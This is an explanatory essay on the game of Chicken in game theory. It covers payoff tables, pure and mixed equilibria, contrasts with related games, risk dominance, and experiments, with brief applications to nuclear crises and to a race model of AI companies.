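# The Game of Chicken: Standoffs in Which Each Side Wants the Other to Yield

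## What the game of Chicken is and how to tell it from similar games

Chicken is a game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each decide whether to hold firm or yield. Each does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Political scientists and economists use the model for standoffs between governments or firms. Biologists call it Hawk-Dove and use it for fights between animals.

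### The standard table

Suppose each driver must choose to go straight or swerve without knowing the other's choice. This gives four possible outcomes. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the driver called Row and the second is for the driver called Column.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Row goes straight | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

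The four payoffs are usually labelled with letters. T ("temptation") is the 9 for going straight against a driver who swerves, R ("reward") is the 7 each when both swerve, S ("sucker") is the 3 for swerving alone, and P ("punishment") is the 0 each for a collision. Any two-player game in which both players' payoffs follow the order T > R > S > P is a game of Chicken. R's place in that order is the least obvious. Stanford's *Chicken*, a short page that uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, explains that two drivers who both swerve lose no honour relative to each other, which is better than being the only chicken but worse than winning.

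A player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, such as a driver, a government or a spider in a web. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything that matters to the player, including pride. A strategy is a plan for playing. "Go straight" and "swerve" are pure strategies because they leave nothing to chance. A player with a mixed strategy picks between them at random, with set probabilities.

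A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most against a given strategy of the other player. If Column swerves, Row gets 9 by going straight and 7 by swerving, so Row should go straight. If Column goes straight, Row gets 0 by going straight and 3 by swerving, so Row should swerve. If Column decides by tossing a fair coin, Row expects 4.5 from going straight (half of 9) and 5 from swerving (the average of 7 and 3), so Row should swerve.

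A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. When Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row would drop from 9 to 7 by switching, and Column from 3 to 0, so neither switches. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Two swerves are not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 9 instead of 7 by going straight. Nor is a collision, because either driver could get 3 instead of 0 by swerving. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one for each possible winner, and a mixed one in which each driver goes straight with probability 2/5. Changing the sizes of the payoffs but not their order can change that probability, but it leaves the pure equilibria the same.

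A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. In the standard table, any move away from the collision is a Pareto improvement. Moves among the other three outcomes are not, because each helps one player and hurts the other. For example, going from 7, 7 to 9, 3 helps Row and hurts Column. Economists call an outcome efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, so every outcome except the collision is efficient.

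### Where the model comes from

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959), in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, compared the drivers' contest with brinkmanship, the policy of pushing a crisis towards war in the expectation that the other side will back down. He took the word from John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state for most of the 1950s. In Russell's version of the game, two very fast cars drive towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle, and the first driver to leave the line becomes "an object of contempt". He objected that people think the game decadent when boys risk only their own lives, yet each side credits its own statesmen with wisdom and courage for playing it with hundreds of millions of lives. He blamed both sides, and he expected the game to end in disaster eventually because losing face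 would come to seem worse than annihilation.

Russell's drivers see each other coming and choose when to swerve, whereas in the table each driver chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. The table leaves out timing, which matters in some crises, but it keeps the ranking of the outcomes, which is enough to tell whether a dispute is Chicken.

Biologists, beginning with John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s, found the same structure in animal fights. Two animals want something worth V. A Hawk attacks. A Dove only displays, and retreats if attacked. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get V/2 each on average. Two Hawks fight until one is injured. Each has an even chance of gaining V or being injured and losing C, so each expects (V − C)/2. In the letters used for the drivers, T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. These payoffs are in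 the order of Chicken exactly when C is greater than V, which makes P negative. For example, if V = 4 and C = 10, the four payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and −3.

### A test for a real standoff

People use "a game of chicken" for almost any quarrel in which neither side gives way. You can check whether the name fits by asking each side to rank four outcomes: it wins, both yield, it yields alone, and neither yields. You can then ask what it would do if it were certain that the other side would not yield. A side that is playing Chicken would yield, though reluctantly, because it prefers yielding alone (S) to neither side yielding (P).

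A game of Chicken doesn't require cars, or even enemies. In an example from *Social Dilemmas*, a school asks a busy parent to help provide refreshments for a party. The parent would most like somebody else to do it. The next best outcome is bringing some of the food, followed by bringing all of it, and the worst is having no party. If the parent is certain that no one else will bring anything, the parent will bring all the food. Both the ranking and this choice fit Chicken.

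In the Prisoner's Dilemma the answer is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry with a substantial revision from October 2025, tells the usual story: two bank robbers sit in separate cells, and each is better off confessing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. The order is T > R > P > S. Exchanging the values of S and P in the standard table is enough to produce it:

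| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
| Row goes straight | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Going straight now earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 9 rather than 7 if the other swerves, and 3 rather than 0 if the other goes straight. In game theory terms, going straight strictly dominates swerving. Even a player who is certain that the other will not swerve goes straight, and the only equilibrium is the one where both go straight and get 3 each.

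Changing a single payoff can also turn Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. This happens in the standard table if the collision stays at 0 and S drops from 3 to −1. It happens in Hawk-Dove when the harm from injury, C, falls below the value of the prize, V. With V = 4 and C = 2, a fight between two Hawks is worth 1 to each, which is more than the 0 for retreating, so attacking is better whatever the other animal does. When C exactly equals V, attacking is never worse than retreating and sometimes better. Russell's fear about nuclear crises has the same form. If statesmen come to dread the cry of "Chicken!" more than the war, S falls below P, and neither government would swerve even if it knew the other would not.

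According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know only his own payoffs. Defecting is his best choice whatever the other player does. In Chicken, a player's best choice depends on what he expects the other player to do, which in turn depends on how the other player ranks the outcomes.

So each side has to take the test separately, and the results may differ. Suppose Row has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Column has those of the standard table. Row goes straight whatever Column does. If Column knows this, it swerves and gets 3. This game has one equilibrium and no real standoff, even if the two sides argue beforehand.

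### The Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes

In the Stag Hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone. If both hunt hares, they get in each other's way.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| Row hunts hare | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter does best when both hunt stag, so neither is tempted to switch to hare if the other hunts stag. Each hunter's best response is to copy the other, which makes both hunting stag and both hunting hare equilibria. The obstacle to the outcome they both prefer is the fear of waiting for a stag alone and going home with nothing.

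In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but Row would rather go to a football match and Column to a concert.

| | Column goes to the match | Column goes to the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes to the match | 9, 7 | 3, 3 |
| Row goes to the concert | 0, 0 | 7, 9 |

This game is closer to Chicken than it looks. It has two pure equilibria, and the players prefer different ones. As in Chicken, a player who is certain that the other won't yield does best by yielding, so Row goes to the concert if Column is sure to be there. The games differ in how the players rank the outcome in which both yield. In Chicken, this is the second-best outcome for both drivers, and nobody is hurt. Here, it leaves Row at the concert and Column at the match, which is the worst of the four outcomes for both of them.

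All four games fit the same letters if "yield" also covers hunting the stag and going to the partner's choice of event.

| Game | Order of payoffs | If sure the other will hold firm | If sure the other will yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Yield | Hold firm |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Hold firm | Hold firm |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Hold firm | Yield |
| Battle of the Sexes | T > S > P > R | Yield | Hold firm |

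### A race that resembles Chicken

Two rivals speeding towards a shared danger, each hoping that the other will brake, may not be playing Chicken. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race with AI companies in mind. They start from a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

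In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Progress also risks a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. That risk depends only on the more advanced firm and ends only when both have stopped. While the risk is small relative to the gains, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

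A driver in Chicken swerves when the other will not, because one driver swerving is enough to save both. By contrast, a firm that stops developing a technology alone prevents nothing, because its rival keeps pushing the technology forward, and the rival's progress reduces the profits of the firm that stopped.

This can be checked with the formulas in the paper's simplest example, where a firm's profits grow at a rate α = 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at a rate β = 0.25 with its rival's. The disaster rate is λ = 1 and the discount rate is r = 0.1. Suppose each firm chooses just once between stopping now and never stopping. Per unit of current profit, the outcome is worth 1/r = 10 to each firm if both stop, and 1/(r + λ − α + β), about 1.18, if both race. If only one stops, the outcome is worth 1/(r + λ + β), about 0.74, to that firm and 1/(r + λ − α), about 1.67, to the rival that races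 on.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 10, 10 | 0.74, 1.67 |
| Firm races | 1.67, 0.74 | 1.18, 1.18 |

The order is R > T > P > S, which makes this a Stag Hunt. More danger would not turn it into Chicken. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if a rival never stops, stopping is worth less than racing on at every stage of the race.

A driver in Chicken benefits from a reputation for never swerving, since the other driver then has to, but in this race the same reputation is ruinous. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty.

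Information about the rival matters for the same reason. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know each other to be rational, neither races past the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology stood still, because a firm that stops there knows the other will notice and follow. If detection is slow, neither firm wants to stop first. With the numbers above, racing forever becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. Faster detection brings a quicker response to a firm that stops first, but it also means a firm loses little by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. When each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, speeding up detection first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection reaches roughly four times the speed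 at which that equilibrium disappears.

The model still resembles Chicken in one respect. If the payoff to being ahead is steep, there are equilibria in which one firm stops early and the other goes further before stopping. Either firm could take either role, but the one that stops second earns more, so each prefers the equilibrium in which the other stops first.

### Failing to reach an agreed outcome, or disagreeing over which one

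The two firms' shared fear of ruin is a different kind of problem from their quarrel over who stops first. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might come into conflict, calls the first a collective action problem and the second a bargaining problem. In a collective action problem, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, everyone prefers the same efficient outcome to the one they are heading for but lacks a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are efficient, and the players insist on different ones. The essay's typical examples are Chicken and the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

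One remedy for collective action problems is a conditional promise to swerve if, and only if, the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two players who can make that promise binding get 7 each instead of 3. If the other side refuses, the player who made the promise goes straight and gets 3, the same as he would have got without offering it.

In Chicken the same promise is dangerous. It works against a driver who has not yet decided, because he can then choose only between 7 and a collision. But if the other driver has already resolved to go straight, keeping the promise means a crash and a payoff of 0, instead of the 3 for swerving. The other driver may have good reason to resolve to go straight, because he gets 9 if his opponent gives way and 7 from a bargain. Two swerves are not an equilibrium, even though they give both drivers the same payoff and have the highest total in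 the table (14, against 12 when one driver wins), and a driver who expects to get more than 7 has no reason to settle for them.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* concludes that greater ability helps much more with collective action than with bargaining. Players who are cleverer, or who have better technology for binding themselves, can build a commitment device to reach an outcome they all want, but a player can also use the same device to bind himself to an outcome that only he wants. That seems right for the standard table, where Column prefers 9 to 7 however intelligent Row is.

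### When a side hides or misjudges its ranking

The test is weak because it relies on honest answers, and Chicken gives the players a reason to lie. A driver who truly prefers a crash to yielding wins against an ordinary driver, so every ordinary driver wants to be mistaken for that kind. The opponent doesn't have to be certain for this to work. If Column thinks Row is immovable with probability q and will otherwise swerve, going straight earns Column 9(1 − q) on average and swerving earns 7(1 − q) + 3q, so swerving is better once q exceeds 2/5. A government that announces it would never back down tells its opponent very little, since it would say the same thing if it intended to back down. Better evidence is how badly a collision would hurt it and what it did the last time an opponent refused to move.

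A side can misstate its strength as easily as its resolve. Two sides ready to fight over something could in principle divide it according to each side's chance of winning instead of fighting. But as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes, one side may suspect the other of bluffing about its chances and have no objective way to check.

Honest players can also misjudge each other. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates several ways this happens, using ancient Athens and Sparta as the example. It would be mistrust if Sparta did not know what the leaders of Athens really wanted, or how strong their navy was. It would be misperception if Sparta mistook the act of a low-level Athenian commander for Athenian policy. It would be misunderstanding if Athens thought a naval build-up confirmed the status quo and assumed Sparta agreed,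 while Sparta saw aggression. Asking for rankings helps only with mistrust. Two governments could know each other's payoffs exactly and still collide because one misread a ship's manoeuvre.

Misjudging how the other side ranks the outcomes does not always make things worse. A driver who mistakes an ordinary opponent for one who would rather crash than swerve will swerve, and nobody crashes. The opposite mistake can be fatal, because the driver may keep going in the hope that the opponent will yield.

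Both sides can also be wrong about which game they are in. Many scholars treated the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each power most wants to be the only one with weapons. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) drew on a survey of the US Senate, answers from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and public declarations by both governments. He concluded that the arms race was better described as a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side ranked mutual disarmament first but wrongly believed that the other would rather be armed alone. Such a belief can sustain itself. A government with the payoffs of the Stag Hunt most wants to disarm together with its rival, which gives it 9. If it thinks the rival has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it expects the rival to arm whatever it does, so it arms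 too, because arming would then give it 3 and disarming 0. The rival sees the weapons and draws the same conclusion. The evidence for the Soviet side is weaker, since the stand-ins were not the Soviet leaders themselves and governments at the time had strong reasons to say they favored disarmament whether or not they did.

A concession might show which game is being played when words cannot. Two years later, Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, an experimental sequel with the same main title, compared matching an opponent's moves from the start with cooperating unconditionally at first and matching afterwards. In theory, the friendly opening should increase cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who was only afraid of the other side learns that there is less to fear, while a player who really wants to win alone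 takes advantage of the concession.

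## Calculating the equilibria and the chance of a collision

Once you know that a standoff is Chicken, you can use the sizes of the payoffs to work out how dangerous it is.

### The two pure equilibria and the mixed one

Let q be the probability that Column goes straight. If Row goes straight, Row gets 9 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, for an average of 9 − 9q. If Row swerves, Row gets 7 with probability 1 − q and 3 with probability q, for an average of 7 − 4q. Going straight is better when q is below 2/5, and swerving is better when it is above. At exactly 2/5, Row expects 5.4 either way. The table is symmetric, so Column's best response depends in the same way on p, the probability that Row goes straight.

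Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on international crises, finds all the equilibria of such a game by going through the possible values of p. If p is above 2/5, Column should swerve, so Row should always go straight. This is the pure equilibrium that Row wins. If p is below 2/5, Column should go straight, so Row should swerve, and Column wins. If p is exactly 2/5, Column does equally well either way. But Row is willing to mix only if q is also 2/5, because at any other value one of Row's choices is better. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 2/5.

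The same steps work with letters. Row is indifferent when T(1 − q) + Pq = R(1 − q) + Sq. Collecting terms gives (T − R)(1 − q) = (S − P)q, and so

q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

A driver gains T − R by going straight against someone who swerves, and saves S − P by swerving against someone who goes straight. In the standard table, these are 2 and 3. In Hawk-Dove the formula reduces to V/C, which is also 2/5 when V = 4 and C = 10.

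### How often the drivers crash

The drivers choose independently, so both go straight with probability 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%. Both swerve 36% of the time, and each driver wins 24% of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is 0.36 × 7 + 0.24 × 9 + 0.24 × 3 = 5.4. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, used this table in an experiment and point out that the drivers would do better, averaging 6 each, if they let a coin toss decide which of them swerves.

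Slantchev argues that the mixed equilibrium resembles a real crisis more than the pure ones do. In a pure equilibrium, both sides know which one will submit, so it is hard to call the situation a crisis. In his example, where the four payoffs are 1, 0, −1 and −5, each government escalates with probability 1/5. War breaks out 4% of the time, and neither side escalates 64% of the time. When at least one side escalates, the chance of war is 11%. The same calculation for the standard table gives 25%, since at least one driver goes straight in 64% of meetings and both do in 16%. A historian who studies only disputes that somebody escalated will therefore see a higher rate of war than the governments faced at the start.

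These percentages depend on how the players feel about risk. Duffy and Feltovich assume that people care only about the average amount of money they will receive. Suppose instead the payoffs are dollars and each driver values a sum at its square root, so extra dollars matter less the more he has. The values become 3, 2.65, 1.73 and 0. Their order is the same, but each driver now goes straight only 17% of the time, and the chance of a crash falls from 16% to about 3%.

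### Crashing without randomising

A crash can happen even if neither driver chooses at random. Suppose each driver thinks the other will go straight with probability 0.3. Going straight then has an expected payoff of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3, and swerving has an expected payoff of 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8. So both drivers go straight, and each gets 0.

Each made the best choice given his beliefs, but in hindsight would rather have swerved and got 3. Economists call a choice optimal *ex ante* if it is best given what the player believes when choosing, and optimal *ex post* if it is best given what the other player actually does. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses this distinction against the common argument that advanced AI systems will avoid conflict because it leaves everyone involved worse off. The essay's author expects very capable agents to mostly avoid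 catastrophic conflict, but not for that reason. Agents who must choose without knowing each other's choice have more incentive to go straight the more they expect the other to swerve, and both may wrongly expect the other to swerve.

Each driver put the chance that the other would go straight at 30%, when the other was certain to do so. In a Nash equilibrium the players' beliefs about each other are correct, but it isn't obvious what would have corrected these drivers' beliefs. Knowing that the other driver is rational does not help. *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey by van Damme (2002), describes a way to find out what rationality alone rules out, which is to cross off every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other player, then repeat with the strategies that remain. In Chicken this process never crosses anything off. Row can go straight because he expects Column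 to swerve, and he can expect this because he thinks Column expects him to go straight. Column can reason the same way about Row, so the two drivers can crash without a flaw in either's reasoning.

Learning what the other player believes can prevent a collision, but it doesn't always produce an equilibrium. If Row alone found out that Column puts the chance at 0.3, he would realise that Column was about to go straight, so he would swerve. If each learned this about the other, both would swerve, and each would then wish he had gone straight.

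Drivers can also crash when their beliefs are correct. In the mixed equilibrium each driver correctly puts the other's chance of going straight at 2/5, yet 16% of meetings end in a collision. Slantchev rightly concludes that a war both sides regret does not prove that their leaders were stupid, evil or irrational. But such a war does not prove that they judged well either. To tell a reasonable gamble from a foolish one, you would need to know what the leaders believed beforehand and on what grounds.

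Players may also deny that they are gambling. Slantchev recalls a radio interview about a Greenpeace plan to send activists in small boats into the path of a large ship. The Greenpeace representative said the crews were in no danger because the ship would turn around. Slantchev calls this nonsense, since a captain who was sure the boats would get out of the way would have no reason to turn. With the payoffs in the standard table, the captain would turn only if he thought there was more than a 40% chance that the boats would stay put.

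### When a collision becomes worse for both drivers

Suppose the payoff from a collision falls from 0 to −10 for both drivers. The formula now gives each driver a 2/(2 + 13) probability of going straight, or about 13%. The chance of a crash drops from 16% to about 1.8%, and each driver's expected payoff rises from 5.4 to about 6.47, so both are better off on average even though a crash would be worse.

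To see why, suppose that Column still went straight 2/5 of the time. Row would now expect only 1.4 from going straight and still 5.4 from swerving, so Row would never go straight. Row becomes indifferent only when q, Column's probability of going straight, falls to 2/15. Both choices then give Row the same expected payoff, so the equilibrium payoff equals the payoff from swerving, 7 − 4q. A driver who swerves never crashes, so a worse collision payoff affects this amount only by lowering q.

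The other payoffs matter too. Each row below makes one change to the standard table, for both drivers.

| Change | Each goes straight | Chance of a collision | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 5.4 |
| Collision worth −10 | 13.3% | 1.8% | 6.47 |
| Collision worth −100 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 6.92 |
| Collision worth 2 | 66.7% | 44% | 4.33 |
| Winning worth 12 | 62.5% | 39% | 4.5 |
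| Yielding alone worth 5 | 28.6% | 8.2% | 6.43 |
| Both yielding worth 8 | 25% | 6.25% | 6.75 |

A bigger prize for winning lowers both drivers' expected payoffs because they crash more often. Raising the payoff for a crash from 0 to 2 has the same effect. Slantchev therefore advises anyone who wants to keep the peace to make the status quo more valuable or to make war worse.

This result assumes that both drivers know the crash has become worse and change their behaviour to match, which may not be true of real dangers. If they still go straight 40% of the time, the lower crash payoff reduces their average payoff from 5.4 to 3.8.

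The calculation also assumes that a crash happens only when both drivers choose to go straight. If brakes sometimes fail, so that the cars collide with some fixed probability whatever the drivers choose, the equilibrium stays the same because both choices are affected equally, but the drivers' expected payoffs fall. With a collision worth −10, the gain over the standard table disappears if the chance of an accident is above about 9.6%. With a collision worth −100, an accident rate of 1.5% is enough, so the argument requires accidents to be rarer when the collision is worse.

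### When a collision becomes worse for one driver only

Now put Row on a motorcycle and Column in a truck. A collision is worth −10 to Row and still 0 to Column.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Row goes straight | 9, 3 | −10, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the motorcyclist (Row) gives way less often than the truck driver (Column), though most people would expect the opposite. Each player's probability of going straight has to leave the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's payoffs. The change in Row's payoffs therefore lowers Column's probability to 2/15, while Row still goes straight with probability 2/5 because Column's payoffs have not changed.

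As a result, Row (the motorcyclist) wins 34.7% of the time and Column (the truck driver) wins 8%. Both swerve 52% of the time, and they crash 5.3% of the time. The motorcyclist wins more than four times as often as the truck driver, and his expected payoff is 6.47, compared with 5.4 for the truck driver.

Slantchev works through a similar puzzle, in which one government comes to value victory more and its opponent then escalates more often. He says common sense is right about how a player wants to react but leaves out the other player's response. If the truck driver kept going straight 40% of the time, the motorcyclist would swerve every time. The truck driver would then go straight every time, which is the pure equilibrium that Column wins. They can stay in a mixed equilibrium only if the truck driver goes straight rarely enough that the motorcyclist is still willing to risk going straight.

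The calculation compares the old mixed equilibrium with the new one but doesn't show how the players would get from one to the other. Their obvious reactions to the change lead to a different outcome.

A driver has "more to lose" here if he saves more by swerving when the other drives straight, relative to what he gains by driving straight when the other swerves. These amounts are 13 and 2 for Row, and 3 and 2 for Column. Multiplying all of Row's payoffs in the standard table by ten, to 90, 70, 30 and 0, would not change either driver's probability of swerving. A government is therefore not more likely to yield, or to win, merely because it cares more about the whole dispute.

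### Risk dominance gives the opposite answer

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way of choosing between pure equilibria that gives the result most people expect. As van Damme explains it, for each equilibrium you work out what each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product *risk dominates* the other.

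In the equilibrium where the motorcyclist yields, he would drop from 3 to −10 by going straight, a loss of 13, and the truck driver would drop from 9 to 7 by swerving, a loss of 2. The product of these losses is 26. In the equilibrium where the truck driver yields, the motorcyclist would lose 2 by swerving and the truck driver would lose 3 by going straight, so the product is 6. The first product is larger, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the motorcyclist, who would lose more in a crash, yields.

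This reasoning assumes the players know that one of the two pure equilibria will come about but are unsure which. The motorcyclist needs to be more than 87% sure that the truck will swerve before he is willing to go straight. The truck driver needs to be only 60% sure that the motorcycle will swerve, so if both are in doubt, the motorcyclist gives up first.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule of multiplying the losses from four requirements. Each game must have exactly one verdict, which can be a tie. The verdict must be a tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. Only the players' best responses may affect the verdict. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must never count against that equilibrium.

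Van Damme also gives an argument, from his work with Hans Carlsson, that does not assume players care about risk dominance. In a version of the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together is worth 4 to each player and hunting it alone is worth 0. The safe option is worth x if the other player also chooses it, and x + 1 if the other goes for the stag. Each player sees x with a slight error. If x is clearly below 0, going for the stag is better whatever the other does, and if x is clearly above 3, the safe option is. A player who sees a value just above 0 knows that the other may have seen one below 0, and so goes for the stag too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher values, and a similar argument works downwards from 3. The two arguments meet at x = 3/2, where risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other. The argument also applies to Chicken, because swapping the names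 of one driver's two choices turns it into a game in which both want to match. It works only if the players think the payoffs could be extreme enough to make one choice better whatever the other player does.

The numbers 26 and 6 also appear in the mixed equilibrium, where the motorcyclist wins with probability 26/75 and the truck driver with probability 6/75. A little algebra shows that in every game of Chicken, the odds of Row winning rather than Column in the mixed equilibrium equal the product for the equilibrium where Row yields divided by the product for the one where Column yields. So whenever the products differ, the side that risk dominance favours wins less often in the mixed equilibrium.

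### Which side yields in practice

The mixed equilibrium gives a frequency for each of the four outcomes, including the crash, but it doesn't predict who will yield in a particular dispute. Risk dominance does predict this, but it can't be used to estimate the danger of a crash because it puts the chance of one at zero.

Risk dominance also fails to select an equilibrium in the standard table, where both products are 6. Harsanyi and Selten required a symmetric game to have a symmetric solution, which leaves only the mixed equilibrium. But if a collision were worth −0.01 to Row instead of 0, the products would be 6.02 and 6, and risk dominance would have Row yield every time. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could turn a 16% chance of a crash into none. Harsanyi and Selten also wanted the solution to depend only on the payoffs, but in a real standoff the players may know who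 backed down last time, and they are unlikely to ignore it.

Some evidence comes from a close relative of Chicken, the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person takes on a burden, such as calling the police. With two people, volunteering corresponds to swerving. The only difference from Chicken is that a volunteer gets the same payoff whether or not the other person also volunteers. Suppose that the benefit is worth 10 to each person, and that volunteering reduces one person's payoff by 2 and the other's by 5. In the mixed equilibrium, the person who loses more by volunteering does so 80% of the time, and the person who loses less does so only 50% of the time. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the person who loses less volunteers, by 40 to 10.

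Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, tested both predictions on data Andreas Diekmann published in 1993 and on new experiments, which included groups of three. Neither prediction fitted well. In some versions people with lower costs volunteered more often, contrary to the mixed equilibrium, but they did not do so consistently, even though risk dominance predicted that they would volunteer in every version Diekmann used. Quantal response equilibrium fitted best. In this model, people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, and they expect others to do the same. The model had an advantage over the two simpler predictions, because the researchers could adjust its level of error to fit the data.

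Allowing for mistakes makes the motorcyclist's caution easier to understand. If the truck driver is equally likely to go straight or swerve, the motorcyclist expects −0.5 from going straight and 5 from swerving. If the motorcyclist is equally likely to do either, the truck driver expects 4.5 from going straight and 5 from swerving. Going straight would be a serious error for the motorcyclist and a trivial one for the truck driver, so if neither has much idea what the other will do, we would expect the motorcyclist to swerve more often. This doesn't settle who gives way in the long run. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace model people who revise their choices over time and sometimes err, and find that the one who eventually volunteers need not be the one with the lowest cost.

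### Should anyone play the mixed equilibrium?

The case for the mixed equilibrium starts from a requirement that van Damme traces to John Nash, that advice on how to play should still be good advice when everyone knows it. If nothing distinguishes the two drivers, both must receive the same advice. If both are told to go straight 30% of the time, each does better by going straight every time. If both are told to go straight half the time, each does better by swerving. If both are told always to swerve, each does better by going straight. The only advice that neither driver has a reason to depart from is to go straight 2/5 of the time.

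A player may have no reason to depart from the equilibrium mixture and still have no reason to choose it. If Column goes straight 2/5 of the time, Row expects 5.4 from going straight, from swerving and from any mixture of the two. Row also gains nothing by picking 2/5 to keep Column indifferent, and Slantchev warns his students against reading the equilibrium as if players chose their mixtures for that purpose.

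Harsanyi proposed an answer to this in 1973. Suppose each driver's mood adds a small amount to his payoff from going straight, anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 with equal likelihood, and only he knows how much. In equilibrium, each driver goes straight if his mood adds more than about 0.019 and otherwise swerves. He therefore goes straight 40.4% of the time, and this figure approaches 40% as the moods get weaker. Neither driver randomises, and each almost always has a definite preference, but they appear to randomise to anyone who can't see their moods. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* reaches a similar result when the private information is instead each player's estimate of how likely the opponent is to find out his strategy. Both accounts explain how the equilibrium frequencies could arise without anyone aiming at them, but neither gives a driver in a single encounter a reason to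 randomise.

The mixed strategy isn't safe either. In a game of pure conflict, such as guessing which hand holds a coin, mixing in the right proportions guarantees a player a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight 2/5 of the time averages only 1.8 against an opponent who always goes straight. Always swerving would guarantee him at least 3.

It also depends on information that a player is unlikely to have. Row's probability comes entirely from Column's payoffs, which Row knows less well than his own. If Row thinks that Column goes straight 35% of the time instead of 40%, his best response is to go straight every time. A player who has an estimate of how often the opponent goes straight can simply go straight if it is below 2/5 and swerve if it is above.

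The mixed equilibrium works better as a forecast of many encounters than of one. A single crisis that ends peacefully is almost no evidence of whether the chance of war was 4%, 16% or zero. In a large population, the same figures can arise without anyone randomising, if 40% of drivers always go straight and the rest always swerve. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, denies that game theory is an attempt to predict behaviour and sees it as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict. That view may be too modest in this case, because experimenters can check the 2/5 in the standard table. When Duffy and Feltovich had people play the game repeatedly against changing opponents, that figure described their choices fairly well.

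## How people and AI models play when nothing helps them coordinate

Unlike Duffy and Feltovich's players, who kept changing opponents, two people who play each other repeatedly can collide far more or far less often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. AI models are even harder to predict, because their choices can depend more on how someone describes the dispute than on its payoffs.

### Worse collisions and bigger teams

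Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran one of the first experiments on the game and published it in 1966 as *The Game of Chicken*. Pairs played many rounds together, and the penalty for a collision varied between versions of the game. Players went straight less often when the penalty was larger.

Like the formula, almost any other account of how people play predicts a drop. Players who are afraid of crashing will swerve more when crashes get worse, and so will the error-prone players assumed by quantal response equilibrium. The formula differs only in the size of the drop it predicts. For example, it predicts a fall from 40% to about 2% when a collision in the standard table becomes worth −100. An experiment with fixed partners is a poor test of that prediction, because the formula treats each round as a separate encounter, but partners who meet many times can reward and punish each other.

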